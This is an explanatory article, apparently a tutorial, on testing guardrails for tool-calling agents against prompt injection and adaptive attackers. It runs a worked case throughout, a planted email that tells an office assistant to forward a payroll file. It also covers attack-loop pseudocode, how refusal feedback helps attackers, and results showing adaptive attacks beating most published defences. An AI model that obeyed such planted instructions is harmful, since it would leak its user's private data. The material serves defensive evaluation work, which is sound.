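# Testing guardrails on tool-calling AI agents against attackers that adapt

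## Tool-calling agents, guardrails and bypasses

A tool-calling agent is a language model connected to software functions, or tools, that search a mailbox, query a database, delete a file or send a message. The model only produces text, so when a task needs an action, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names one function and fills in its arguments. Ordinary program code then carries out the request. The agent acts with its user's authority but chooses its actions partly based on text that strangers wrote. A *guardrail* is any mechanism, inside the prompt or outside the model, that tries to stop an unauthorised tool call. Developers test guardrails by attacking them and counting the attacks that succeed. That count depends a good deal on the attacker, because one who changes approach after each refusal will usually succeed more often than one who works through a fixed list.

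### One task, step by step

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps. The agent receives one prompt from the developer and one from the user. It may then fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. The model generates a tool call, the environment executes it, and the result is added to the context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The loop repeats until the task is done.

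Suppose that Ruth, the office manager at a small building firm, asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages and confirm Thursday's delivery with the timber supplier. The assistant has one tool that lists messages, one that opens a message, and `send_email`, which sends a message and can attach files from the firm's shared folder. The assistant lists the messages and opens them one by one. The third is from a stranger, who writes a few ordinary lines about a price quotation and then tells the assistant to forward payroll.xlsx to an address outside the firm.

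That paragraph enters the context alongside Ruth's request. If the model follows it, the next output is a call to `send_email` with the outside address as recipient and payroll.xlsx as attachment. This call has the same form as the delivery confirmation that follows a moment later. A guardrail between the model and the tools allows or refuses the call. If the call goes through, the mail program sends the file and returns a notice of success. The loop then continues, and Ruth gets her summary and may not notice that the file was sent.

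### Why the planted paragraph works

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in data that an agent reads, to redirect the agent's actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a spam email that makes an assistant gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. Agents are vulnerable because they hold the developer's prompt, the user's request and every tool result in one context, whereas a conventional program receives commands and data through separate interfaces. Wang and colleagues point out that the separators between these parts are only text, so untrusted content can imitate trusted content.

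In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and is tricked by another party into using it. Ruth's assistant is allowed to send the firm's files because Ruth is. The stranger isn't allowed to send them, but can get them sent by tricking the assistant into using Ruth's permission.

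Meta's rule says an agent should not run without supervision if, in one session, it can process untrustworthy input, reach private data, and change things or communicate externally. Ruth's assistant can do all three, and it would be of little use to her if it couldn't. Guardrails exist roughly for cases like this, where the developer cannot remove any of these abilities and something has to check how the agent uses them.

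### The kinds of guardrail

A *hardened prompt* affects only the model's behaviour. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, the hardened prompt puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats the reminder after every tool result. *Marking of untrusted text*, often called spotlighting, changes the tool results as they enter the context. *INFUSE* wraps each result in start and end labels that name its source, and adds a line telling the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Ruth's assistant would then read the stranger's message between two labels. Both measures make the model less likely to propose the forwarding call, but neither can block the call if the model proposes it. The NCSC's objection applies to both, because they impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently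 have one.

A *detector* examines a tool result before the model reads it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate that runs several classifiers (text patterns, statistical tests, trained models) on the raw result, then blocks it, flags it or neutralises it by quoting. If the detector catches instructions that a stranger planted in the result, the model never has the chance to obey them. However, the detector classifies only the text and doesn't assess how the model would have responded. It may therefore rate a harmless message that discusses instructions to assistants as more suspicious than a well-disguised attack.

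The remaining guardrails act later, between a proposed call and its execution, at what Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls the chokepoint. One is a *second model that judges each call* against the user's original request. If the agent handling Ruth's request proposes to mail the payroll to an unknown address, a competent judge should object. But the judge is also a language model, and it sometimes blocks legitimate calls and allows adversarial ones. In Shaw's test with the model gpt-5.6-terra, the judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls, a figure based on several hundred decisions, and let through the one adversarial call it faced. One call is far too few to estimate how many attacks such a judge would catch.

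A *deterministic monitor* is fixed code that allows or refuses each proposed call by rule, without consulting a model. How much it stops depends on how narrow the rules are:

- A tool allow-list names the tools that the agent may use. It does not help Ruth, because confirming the delivery requires `send_email` and the forwarding call uses the same tool.
- Argument checks look at the values in the call. A rule that recipients must be in the firm's address book stops the outside address. It would not stop a stranger who had taken over the account of a listed contact.
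- Permissions tied to the task allow only what the request needs: here, one message to the timber supplier, with no attachment. The forwarding call fails on both counts.

Even the third can miss an attack. A planted instruction could make the assistant confirm Friday when Ruth said Thursday, and the rules would allow the message because it goes to the right person and has no attachment. The protection also depends on how the permissions are set. *ClawGuard* (2026) has the user confirm the rule set, which the monitor then enforces at every tool call. Shaw's version classifies the user's intent and exposes only the tools that intent requires, so a wrong classification produces a wrong permission.

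Developers often combine these guardrails. *LivePI* (2026) puts a prompt filter in front of the model and a rule-based check in front of the tools, because the rule-based check acts only after the model has taken in the planted text. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six classes of defence, which also include retraining the model and redesigning the whole agent. Retraining and redesign change the agent more than they guard it, but the same tests apply to them.

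### What the attacker can observe

To improve on a failed attempt, an attacker needs some indication of why it failed, and the guardrails differ in how much they reveal.

| Guardrail | Acts on | What the stranger can observe when it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened prompt | The model's choice of call | The file does not arrive; there is no refusal to observe |
| Marking of untrusted text | Tool results entering the context | The same |
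| Detector | Tool results before the model reads them | The file does not arrive, and perhaps the whole message goes unanswered |
| Judging model | Each proposed call | A refusal, if word of it gets back; the same call may fare differently next time |
| Deterministic monitor | Each proposed call | A refusal, if word of it gets back; the same call in the same situation always meets the same answer |

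The developer partly controls what an attacker learns from a refusal. A guardrail can refuse silently or explain itself, and an explanation helps the agent finish the legitimate task by another route but may also help the attacker. If Ruth's assistant writes back that it cannot send files to anyone outside the address book, the stranger learns which rule to work around. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an attacker that reads every public refusal. Attackers reached their goal in 30.3% of cases against a silent guardrail and in 39.3% when the guardrail explained its refusals using hand-written rules. A trained method of wording the explanations lowered the rate to 31.1% and still let the agent finish 9.8 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks under attack.

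Their attacker has unusually broad access, since it can rewrite both the messages and the tool results that reach the agent. Shaw's attacker can only put text into documents that the agent will read, and cannot see the guardrail's configuration. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 28 assume that the attacker has no access to the model's internals and works from what it can observe, such as replies, scores, logs, or whether the attack succeeded. A test result is hard to interpret unless the tester states what access the attacker had.

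### Attempts, campaigns and rates

An *attempt* is one attack input run once against the guarded agent, as when the stranger sends one message and the assistant processes it. A *campaign* is a series of attempts by one attacker at one goal, up to a fixed limit, such as ten messages aimed at the payroll file. A *block* is the guardrail's refusal of a proposed call. A *bypass* is an attempt in which the attacker's intended effect occurs despite the guardrail, which in this example means that the payroll file leaves the firm.

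A *static attack* is fixed in advance, without knowledge of the guardrail or its responses. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt using knowledge of the guardrail or its responses so far. A low success rate for static templates is weak evidence that a guardrail will stop an adaptive attacker. Ji and colleagues built three attacks aimed at known weaknesses of particular defences, and one of them raised attack success nearly fivefold. They also cite a re-test of twelve published defences in which adaptive attacks bypassed all twelve. They still defend testing with static templates on the reasonable grounds that real attackers tend to have little computing power and little knowledge of their target.

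The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that end in a bypass or, where a report says so, the share of campaigns that do. The two can differ widely. Suppose an attacker runs 20 campaigns of ten attempts each, and six campaigns have exactly one successful attempt while the rest have none. The ASR per attempt is 6/200, or 3%. The share of campaigns with at least one bypass within *k* attempts, written ASR@*k*, is 6/20, or 30%, at *k* = 10. Published figures include both kinds. Man and colleagues allow five attempts per scenario in their own benchmark and count a scenario as a success if any attempt reaches the goal, but their figures for AgentDojo, an older benchmark, use one attempt per scenario.

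An attack success rate (ASR) means little without *benign completion*, the share of legitimate tasks that the guarded agent still finishes. A guardrail that refuses every call has an ASR of zero and is useless. Man and colleagues measure completion both with no attacker present and under attack. The second measurement catches cases where the attack fails but also keeps the agent from finishing its legitimate task. For example, the agent may leave the payroll file where it is but never message the timber supplier about Thursday.

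### Proposal, block and effect

The model proposing the attacker's call, the guardrail blocking it, and the effect occurring are separate events, and only the last is a bypass. The file can stay in the firm because the model ignored the planted paragraph, because the guardrail refused the call, or because the call went through but the mail program failed to find the attachment. All three count as zero in an ASR. For this reason, Man and colleagues check the state of the environment after every approved change and disregard what the agent attempted or claimed. They count harm even if it is later reversed. Shaw's harness logs blocked calls separately, which distinguishes attacks the guardrail stopped from those the agent never attempted.

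Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much a guardrail's share of a system's refusals can vary. They tested chat and image models, not tool calls, with a text guardrail in front of the model. When the guardrail received the attack as the attacker sent it, it accounted for 41–45% of the refusals, and the model accounted for the rest. When the same kind of request arrived as an image, which the guardrail could not read, its share fell to zero, but the system as a whole still refused often enough to look protected. In an agent with a check at the chokepoint, the model acts before the check, so the check can be credited only with stopping calls that the model proposed.

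*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models with 156 static attacks per guardrail and model, recording separately whether the model proposed the attacker's call and whether the attack took effect. Behind a monitor with task-tied permissions, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attacks, and 1% of attacks took effect. When the team added marking and a detector to that monitor, no attack succeeded against either model. The smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 12% of attacks, but the larger one never did. The larger model's result is therefore evidence for the marking and the detector against those particular attacks, but not for the monitor, which had no attacker's call to refuse.

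Both runs would appear in a results table as 0 of 156, because no attack got through. A reader could not tell from this figure which part of the system stopped the attacks, whether an attacker who adapted would have done better, or whether the 156 attacks amount to 156 separate pieces of evidence.

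## Checking that the test measures the guardrail

A count such as 0 of 156 also depends on the harness, the program that runs the test. The harness builds the agent's mailbox or file system, plants the attack, starts the agent and checks whether the attack succeeded. If it plants the attack in a message that the agent never opens, the count will be zero even if the guardrail is weak. A harness that counts legitimate emails as the attacker's will report a high attack success rate, no matter how strong the guardrail is. Neither error crashes the program, and the results can look normal.

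### Four defects in one harness

In September 2026 Shaw audited an existing prompt-injection benchmark and found four errors of this kind. The most basic was that 39 of the 43 payloads (the planted instructions) never reached the agent's environment. Each scenario had a free-text field describing where the payload should go, and the harness planted the payload only if that text matched one of four strings in its code. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning, yet it ran all 43 scenarios and counted each as an attack. In most of them the agent saw only the default contents of a shared environment, so the suite amounted to one stock payload repeated dozens of times. In Shaw's corrected harness, every payload has an exact address, such as a named file or a database column, and the run stops if the address does not exist.

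The old harness also scored attacks by tool name, recording a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted used, regardless of the arguments. Under that rule, Ruth's delivery confirmation would count as a theft of the payroll file, because both actions use `send_email`. In the same 258 recorded runs, Shaw counted 56 successful attacks (21.7%) when scoring by tool name and three (1.2%) when scoring by arguments. The fix is a success condition that names the tool and constrains its arguments, such as a call to `send_email` with the attacker's address as recipient. A single executed call has to satisfy the whole condition.

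The false-blocking rate was wrong for a different reason. All the legitimate tasks shared a few emails and files and one database table, so some tasks needed a file that wasn't there. When the agent failed these tasks, the harness counted the failures as false blocking. It also counted failures this way when a model could not write a valid tool call. The clearest symptom was a high rate of false blocking in runs that had no guardrail. One model, gemma4:12b, had a reported false-blocking rate of 100%, which the earlier report attributed to an inability to use tools. In the corrected harness, it made valid calls on ten out of ten simple tasks.

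Shaw gives each scenario its own environment and screens each model on ten tasks before measuring its security. The model qwen2.5-coder:7b failed all ten. Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable because every attack on an agent that cannot act will fail.

The fourth defect was that the harness saved only percentages, so nobody could discover the other three from its output. The corrected version stores a trace of every scenario, with the environment, each call and its arguments, any layer that blocked it, and the evaluation of the success condition. It also records the versions of the model, the code and the test suite. With stored traces, a tester can correct a scoring error without running the agent again, but has to rerun a scenario if the attack never reached the agent.

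Together, the corrections lowered the attack success rate against one small model, llama3.1:8b, from a reported 62.8% to 0 of 43. Some of that drop came from a change of attack, because the old harness mostly delivered one crude payload and the new one delivered 43 subtler ones. Shaw therefore claims only that the reported vulnerability does not appear under a valid harness, not that the model is safe. The audit covers a single benchmark, so it does not show how common these defects are elsewhere.

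### What makes an attempt valid

A scenario can run without errors and still measure nothing. An attempt is evidence about a guardrail only if it meets four conditions:

- The payload reaches the agent. Its address has to exist, and the legitimate task has to lead the agent to read what is there. The trace can confirm this afterwards: llama3.1:8b opened the planted content in 41 of the 43 attacks.
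- The attacker's success condition can fire. If it names a tool that the agent doesn't have, a zero is certain.
- Legitimate calls cannot trigger it.
- The harness checks the effect in the environment, for example by looking for the payroll file in the outgoing mail.

Shaw's harness tests the first three before any run and rejects a suite that fails them. For the fourth, it runs database commands on a real database engine, so deletions take effect, but it judges whether the attack succeeded by the executed calls.

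*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks both the agent's tool calls and the final state of the database. The agents handle customer service for a retailer, and a simulated customer tries to talk them into actions that the retailer's policy forbids. Sending a password-reset link to a stranger leaves the database unchanged, so it shows up only in the log of calls. Comparing the final database with the correct one catches unauthorised changes that the agent made with a permitted tool.

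The test also depends on the simulated customer carrying out the attack. The customer is a language model, and the provider's safety filter sometimes stopped it from playing the attacker. This happened in four of 153 attack tasks against Claude Opus 4.8 and four of 153 against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hashemi Rad and colleagues discarded those eight runs. When they repeated the tasks with a different model as the customer, the agent failed all eight. Scoring the original runs as zeros would have credited the agents with resisting attacks that never took place.

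### Testing the whole agent or the guardrail alone

In an end-to-end test, the tester plants a message and waits to see what the agent does. The tester can instead leave out the model and send attack calls straight to the guardrail. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this assume-compromise evaluation, because the tester assumes that the attacker already controls the model. In the Parallax design, a separate process checks every action the model proposes. Its default configuration blocked 277 of 280 attack cases (98.9%) with no false positives, and its strictest configuration blocked all 280.

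In a direct test, every case exercises the guardrail, the model's caution cannot make the guardrail look better than it is, and the result still holds if the developer changes the model. But the 98.9% is a share of a fixed list of 280 cases, and does not measure how often an agent under attack would propose such calls. An attacker who can retry also has no reason to spread attempts evenly over the list, and may concentrate on calls like the three that got through.

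Suppose the stranger sends Ruth's assistant 200 messages. The assistant opens 180 of them and proposes the forwarding call in 60 cases. The guardrail blocks 57 of those calls, and the payroll file leaves the firm three times.

| Denominator | Bypass rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 messages sent | 1.5% | The whole system, including messages that the assistant never opened |
| 180 messages opened | 1.7% | The model and the guardrail together, on text that the assistant read |
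| 60 forwarding calls proposed | 5% | The guardrail, on the calls that this model proposed |

A direct test measures the last of these rates, using calls that the tester wrote. Multiplying the three rates gives the rate per message: 180/200 × 60/180 × 3/60 = 1.5%. If the firm switched to a model that was easier to fool and proposed the call 120 times, the same guardrail would let about six files out, and the rate per message would double to 3%.

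Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a deterministic monitor, Tool-Guard, both directly and end to end. It blocked 21 of the 23 attack calls (91%) that they fed to it directly. In the end-to-end test, averaged over six models, the agents made a forbidden call or an unauthorised change in 17.3% of attack episodes without a guardrail and in 8.4% with Tool-Guard, so the monitor removed only about half of the violations.

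The two calls that passed probably explain part of the difference. Both break the policy only because of something said in the conversation, which the monitor does not read. In one, the agent sends a reset link to an address on file after the customer has said she can no longer access that inbox. The two calls are a small part of the list, but they belong to scenarios in which unguarded agents failed most of the time.

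The numerator needs the same care, because it can include failures that are not bypasses. The main measure in that benchmark, the attack-induced failure rate, fell only from 39.3% to 30.9% with Tool-Guard. More than half of the original 39.3% came from episodes in which the agent did nothing forbidden but failed to complete the legitimate request that the customer fell back on. Tool-Guard did not reduce these service failures, which is unsurprising because it can only refuse calls.

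### What agents do after a block

A block does not end an attempt, because the agent can try something else. Hashemi Rad and colleagues return each blocked call to the agent with the reason and a permitted next step, and let the conversation continue. In episodes with at least one block, the agents still reached the correct final state 91.7% of the time with Tool-Guard and 64.6% of the time with Policy-Guard, a second model that reads the conversation and judges each call. Both figures combine attack episodes with ordinary ones, so they measure recovery from blocks in general, not resistance to attackers.

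Policy-Guard's figure is probably lower largely because it blocked calls that it should have allowed. It blocked 32% of the calls it checked, compared with 7% for Tool-Guard. In 101 of 1,242 ordinary episodes, it never approved a call that the task authorised, and the agent failed 100 of those episodes. In one of them, the customer's record already showed an approved refund. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times for lack of proof that someone had reviewed the claim, and the agent then passed the customer to a human.

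Such hand-offs can also distort the attack figures. In a longer version of the test, the customer makes an honest, unrelated request before attacking. If the agent hands over to a human before the attack begins, Hashemi Rad and colleagues exclude the episode, since there was no attack to resist. In one set of 353 such tasks, Policy-Guard raised the number of these exclusions from one to 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from two to 29 for GPT-5.6-SOL. If the agent would have failed the excluded episodes more often than the rest, excluding them lowered the failure rate without making the agent any better at resisting attacks.

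A tester can guard against this by reporting the exclusions for each condition and recomputing the result, counting every excluded episode first as safe and then as a failure. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did so for their main comparison, which had few exclusions. In the least favourable case, Tool-Guard reduced the failure rate by 7.0 percentage points instead of 8.4.

### When the scorer misses bypasses

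Even a valid attempt can end in a bypass that the scorer fails to record. The *sensitivity* of a scorer, written *s*, is the share of real bypasses that it records. Suppose that it never raises a false alarm. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the recorded rate *q* is *s* × *p*, and so

*p* = *q* / *s*.

With six recorded bypasses in 200 attempts, *q* is 3%. If the scorer catches 80% of bypasses, the estimated true rate is 3% / 0.8 = 3.75%.

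When the scorer records no bypasses, the estimated bypass rate is still zero after dividing by the scorer's sensitivity, *s*. But the upper bound, the largest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, rises if the sensitivity is below 1. The data directly limit only the recorded rate, which is *s* × *p*, where *p* is the true rate. If the upper bound on the recorded rate is *u*, the upper bound on the true rate is *u* / *s*. A bound of 3% therefore becomes 3.75% at a sensitivity of 0.8 and 6% at 0.5.

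If a guardrail's true bypass rate is 2%, a perfect scorer has a 13% chance of recording no bypasses in 100 independent attempts (0.98¹⁰⁰). A scorer that misses half of all bypasses has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a count of zero from it is much weaker evidence of a low bypass rate.

Sensitivities this low do occur. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) used text patterns to find certain statements in coding agents' final messages, then read many of the messages. The patterns had caught 16 of the 27 messages known to point out a planted instruction, and seven of the 28 known to ask for confirmation before a destructive action. The sensitivities were therefore at most about 59% and 25%, because some of the messages that the patterns didn't flag were never read. Dhuri used request logs and code changes, not these patterns, to determine whether an agent had crossed a security boundary.

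The simple division fails if the scorer also raises false alarms. In the same study, automatic checkers reported 31 faults in the agents' code, and all 31 were false alarms. If a scorer wrongly flags a share *f* of the attempts that were not bypasses, then *q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The tool-name scorer in Shaw's audit wrongly flagged 53 of the 255 runs that were not bypasses, so *f* was 20.8%, and it caught all three real bypasses. The formula corrects the scorer's measured bypass rate from 21.7% to 1.2%. When bypasses are rare, nearly all the runs that such a scorer flags are false positives.

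To estimate *s*, the tester runs the scorer on bypasses already known to be real. Overall agreement with human raters can't replace this estimate because it mixes misses with false alarms. A small audit also leaves *s* uncertain. A scorer that catches 16 of 20 known bypasses might have a true sensitivity of only about 0.6, so a cautious tester would divide by 0.6 rather than 0.8. An estimate from old attacks also may not apply to new ones, because the scorer may not recognise their effects.

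### The run without the guardrail

A *positive control* is a run in which the test should detect what it is looking for. For a guardrail test, that means running the same attacks on the same agent with the guardrail off. If the harness records no successful attacks in that run, then recording none with the guardrail on is not evidence that the guardrail works.

Dhuri's study, published in November 2026, lost this control by accident. It tested whether a one-page file of rules in a code repository keeps coding agents from crossing security boundaries. Three of these boundaries involved requests to a mock web service. In one case, the agent was refused but could do the job through a forbidden route. In another, there was a stray credential near a destructive command. In the third, the agent met a planted instruction to send away its access token. A gate of fixed code in front of the service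 refused forbidden requests.

The plan was to run the agents with and without the gate, and in each case with and without the rules file. A script error put all of these runs behind the gate. Dhuri counted crossings from the service's own records, and requests that the gate refused never reached the service. All six combinations of boundary and file therefore came out at 0 of 15, and would have done so whatever the agents tried.

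The gate's log records forbidden requests that the zeros don't count. An agent sent at least one in five of the 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate refused 11 requests in all, seven of them from a single run. Another 45 runs had no gate and used a neutral file in place of the rules. In seven of those, the same kinds of request reached the service.

Those runs only partly replace the missing control, because the file was different and an agent behaves differently after being refused. The gate also removed one planted instruction before the agents could read it, so six of the 90 runs contained no attack on the model. Dhuri reports the error and draws no conclusion about whether the rules file works at these boundaries.

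A control can also run as planned and show that the attacks are too weak. In Shaw's corrected harness, one of 43 attacks succeeded against gpt-5.6-terra with no guardrail, and none of 43 against llama3.1:8b. A guardrail that scores 0 of 43 has therefore prevented at most one bypass. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios per condition, and considers the comparisons between guardrails on gpt-5.6-terra too small to be conclusive. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found a 17.3% violation rate without a guardrail, which leaves much more room for a guardrail to make a difference.

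If the control shows zero bypasses, either the harness cannot record a bypass or the agent resists these attacks without the guardrail. To find out which, the tester can leave the guardrail off and have the harness execute a scripted copy of the attacker's call, which sends payroll.xlsx to the outside address in the test mailbox. If the scorer records nothing, the harness is broken. If it records a bypass, the harness works and the attacks are too weak for this model, so the tester needs stronger attacks, a more susceptible model, or a direct test of the guardrail.

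An adaptive attacker complicates the comparison because it sends different messages when it meets no refusals. The control still shows that the harness can record a bypass, but the gap between the two rates reflects the attacker's change of behaviour as well as the calls the guardrail stopped.

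## How an attacker that learns from blocked attempts is built

An adaptive test replaces the list of attacks used in a static test with an attacker, either a program or a person. The tester has to decide what that attacker knows, what it sees after each attempt, what it remembers and how many attempts it gets. Published results for one detector on one benchmark range from under 5% to over 70%, partly because three teams made these decisions differently.

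### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks on language models repeat the same four steps, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker proposes a candidate, scores the target's response to it, selects the most promising candidates so far, and updates the way it writes the next one. With the four settings added, the loop looks like this:

```
settings: knowledge, feedback, memory, budget

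record = any attacks the attacker starts with
for attempt = 1 to budget:
    candidate = propose(goal, knowledge, record)
    outcome   = run candidate against the guarded agent
    if the harness finds the attacker's effect:
        return "bypass", attempt
    seen   = the part of outcome that feedback lets through
    score  = rate(seen, goal)
    add (candidate, seen, score) to record
    record = the most useful entries that fit in memory
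return "no bypass", budget
```

One pass through this code is one campaign. The harness and the attacker judge each attempt separately. The harness checks the outgoing mail for payroll.xlsx, while the attacker has to judge from only the information the feedback setting allows.

Suppose the stranger's first message to Ruth's assistant fails. If the refusal gives no details, the stranger learns only that this message didn't work. If it includes a reason, such as the address-book rule, the stranger learns that rewording the message won't help. If it includes a score, such as a detector's estimate that the message is 92% likely to be an attack, the stranger can compare two failed messages and build on the one with the lower score.

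An attacker can know about both the model and the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model: its weights and internal states, its outputs with their probabilities, or its final output alone. Knowledge of the guardrail is separate and can range from nothing to the full source code. The attacker also needs a record of its earlier attempts to build on them, because without one the loop amounts to repeated guessing.

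### What feedback is worth

An attacker can't learn much from knowing only whether each attempt succeeded. If the first fifty attempts fail, they all score zero, and the attacker can't tell which came closest. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search then becomes essentially random. Their search attacker therefore reads the agent's output, and a separate critic model scores that output from 1 to 10.

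*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that gets a graded score from successes alone. The attacker plants one text that the agent will read while serving several different user requests, then counts the runs in which the attack works. A text that works for five requests out of eight ranks above one that works for two. Some real attackers could do the same. For example, a thief who redirects payments to his own account can count the payments that arrive, though not the attempts that fail.

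More feedback doesn't always make an attacker stronger. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the reason for each failure and the internal scores of PIGuard, a trained detector of planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to the attacker writing text that passed the detector but no longer got the agent to comply. They ran each setting only once, so some of the gap may be chance.

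In other tests, however, more information helped the attacker. Man and colleagues found that explained refusals raised attack success. Nasr and colleagues found a similar effect with MELON, a guardrail that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as the attacker's. Their search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing MELON's method and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Because the results conflict, a tester who wants to find the worst case can't assume that the best-informed attacker is the strongest, and has to test attackers with different amounts of information.

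### Search, reinforcement learning and people

A search attacker keeps a database of past candidates and asks a language model to improve some of them. A reinforcement-learning attacker changes the attacking model itself to make it more likely to write texts like those that scored well. The two differ mainly in how much feedback they need, and human attackers can work with less feedback than either. The last column gives the effort that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

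| Attacker | Feedback it needs | Where it keeps what it learns | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent's output, preferably with a graded score | A database of candidates and scores | Up to 800 attempts per scenario |
| Reinforcement learning | A numerical score for every candidate | The attacking model's weights | 32 sessions of five attempts per sample |
| People | Success or failure, and whatever the agent shows | Their own experience | An open contest with over 500 participants |

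Attacks that follow the target model's gradients need access to its weights. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used them against only one defence.

The scores for reinforcement learning came largely from the probability that the target model assigned to the output the attacker wanted. The stranger who emails Ruth's assistant never sees that probability. Such a score can also reward the wrong thing. One attacker built by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, but the higher score reflected only the tendency of language models to repeat what they have just read. The researchers therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

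The rule for counting a success matters just as much. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted memory records with false claims of authority to see whether agents would delete protected files. Across the same 14,294 trials, the average attack success rate was 1.21% under the original rule, which required the call to name the protected directory. It was 12.9% when Leong also counted calls on a parent directory, and 20.2% when any delete call counted. An attacker trained on the loosest rule could score highly without threatening the protected files.

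The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces where agents use tools. Participants wrote text to be placed in a tool result, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and learned whether the attack had worked. They did not know whether a guardrail was present. Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge.

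On the 29 scenarios that both groups faced, the search attacker succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in each. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attacker beat the other two. Much of the human advantage therefore probably came from having many people start independently on each scenario, while the search attacker started only once. Attacking programs that work as a group and share what they learn may also do better with more members.

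The contest also shows why the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of an adaptive attacker. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a guardrail and 43.7% succeeded when untrusted text was marked. Marking is unlikely to have made the agent that much more vulnerable. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting variants of it, which would raise the rate.

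### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the re-test that Ji and colleagues cite, Nasr and colleagues used these attackers against twelve published defences. The defences were hardened prompts, marking, retrained models, detectors, and schemes such as MELON that depend on a test the attacker doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates rose above 90% under adaptive attack. Marking and a prompt that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text had held the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks to as little as 1%. The search attacker exceeded 95% against both. Against a model retrained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

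These figures can't be used to rank the defences. A defence with 71% on one benchmark may be weaker than one with 96% on another. Nasr and colleagues generally followed the evaluation in each original paper, so they tested eight defences on AgentDojo, two on harmful requests to chat models, and two on text tasks with no tools. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence.

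Results within AgentDojo are easier to compare because the search attacker faced the same models with and without each guardrail. The attacker succeeded in all scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no guardrail. Marking lowered its success rate to 99%, and PIGuard lowered it to 71%. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without a guardrail.

None of the twelve defences is a deterministic monitor. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against them. The study is therefore strong evidence against static testing and against guardrails that try to recognise or resist malicious text, but not evidence about rules enforced on tool calls.

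### Raising the budget

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. When a tester records no bypass, a longer campaign might still have found one. The tester can check by raising the budget and seeing whether the result changes.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, did this with their own guardrail. AttriGuard repeats each step of the agent's work after a language model has removed whatever reads like a command from the untrusted text. If the agent no longer proposes a tool call that it proposed with the original text, AttriGuard attributes the call to the untrusted text and blocks it. They adapted the search attacker of Nasr and colleagues, gave it a description of the guardrail, and let it see which calls the guardrail blocked and some of the signals behind each decision.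 They sampled 61 AgentDojo scenarios and first allowed 200 attempts on each, then 500.

| Guardrail, with Gemini 2.5 as the agent | Static attack | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor (a language model that deletes planted instructions) | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

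The adaptive figures are the shares of scenarios with at least one bypass within 200 attempts (ASR@200) and within 500 (ASR@500). The extra 300 attempts broke five more scenarios against MELON, three against PIGuard, one against PromptArmor and none against AttriGuard, which stayed at four out of 61. AttriGuard's flat result is more convincing because the attacker did benefit from the larger budget against the other three.

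He and colleagues tested their own design, and they used a stricter setting for the adaptive test than in their main experiments. In all four bypasses on Gemini, and in those on a second model, the attacker was trying to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass as a reasonable step in the user's task. The 6.6% therefore depends partly on how many such goals the sample contained. Changing the delivery day in Ruth's confirmation would be another such goal.

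A tester with a larger budget of attempts can also run more campaigns instead of a longer one. The search attacker of Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and its results varied considerably between runs. They suspect that it would gain more from parallel runs than from continuing a single run. A tester with 800 attempts might therefore do better with eight campaigns of 100 than with one of 800. A probability model can estimate how fast success should grow with the number of attempts.

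### A cheap attacker against ten guardrails

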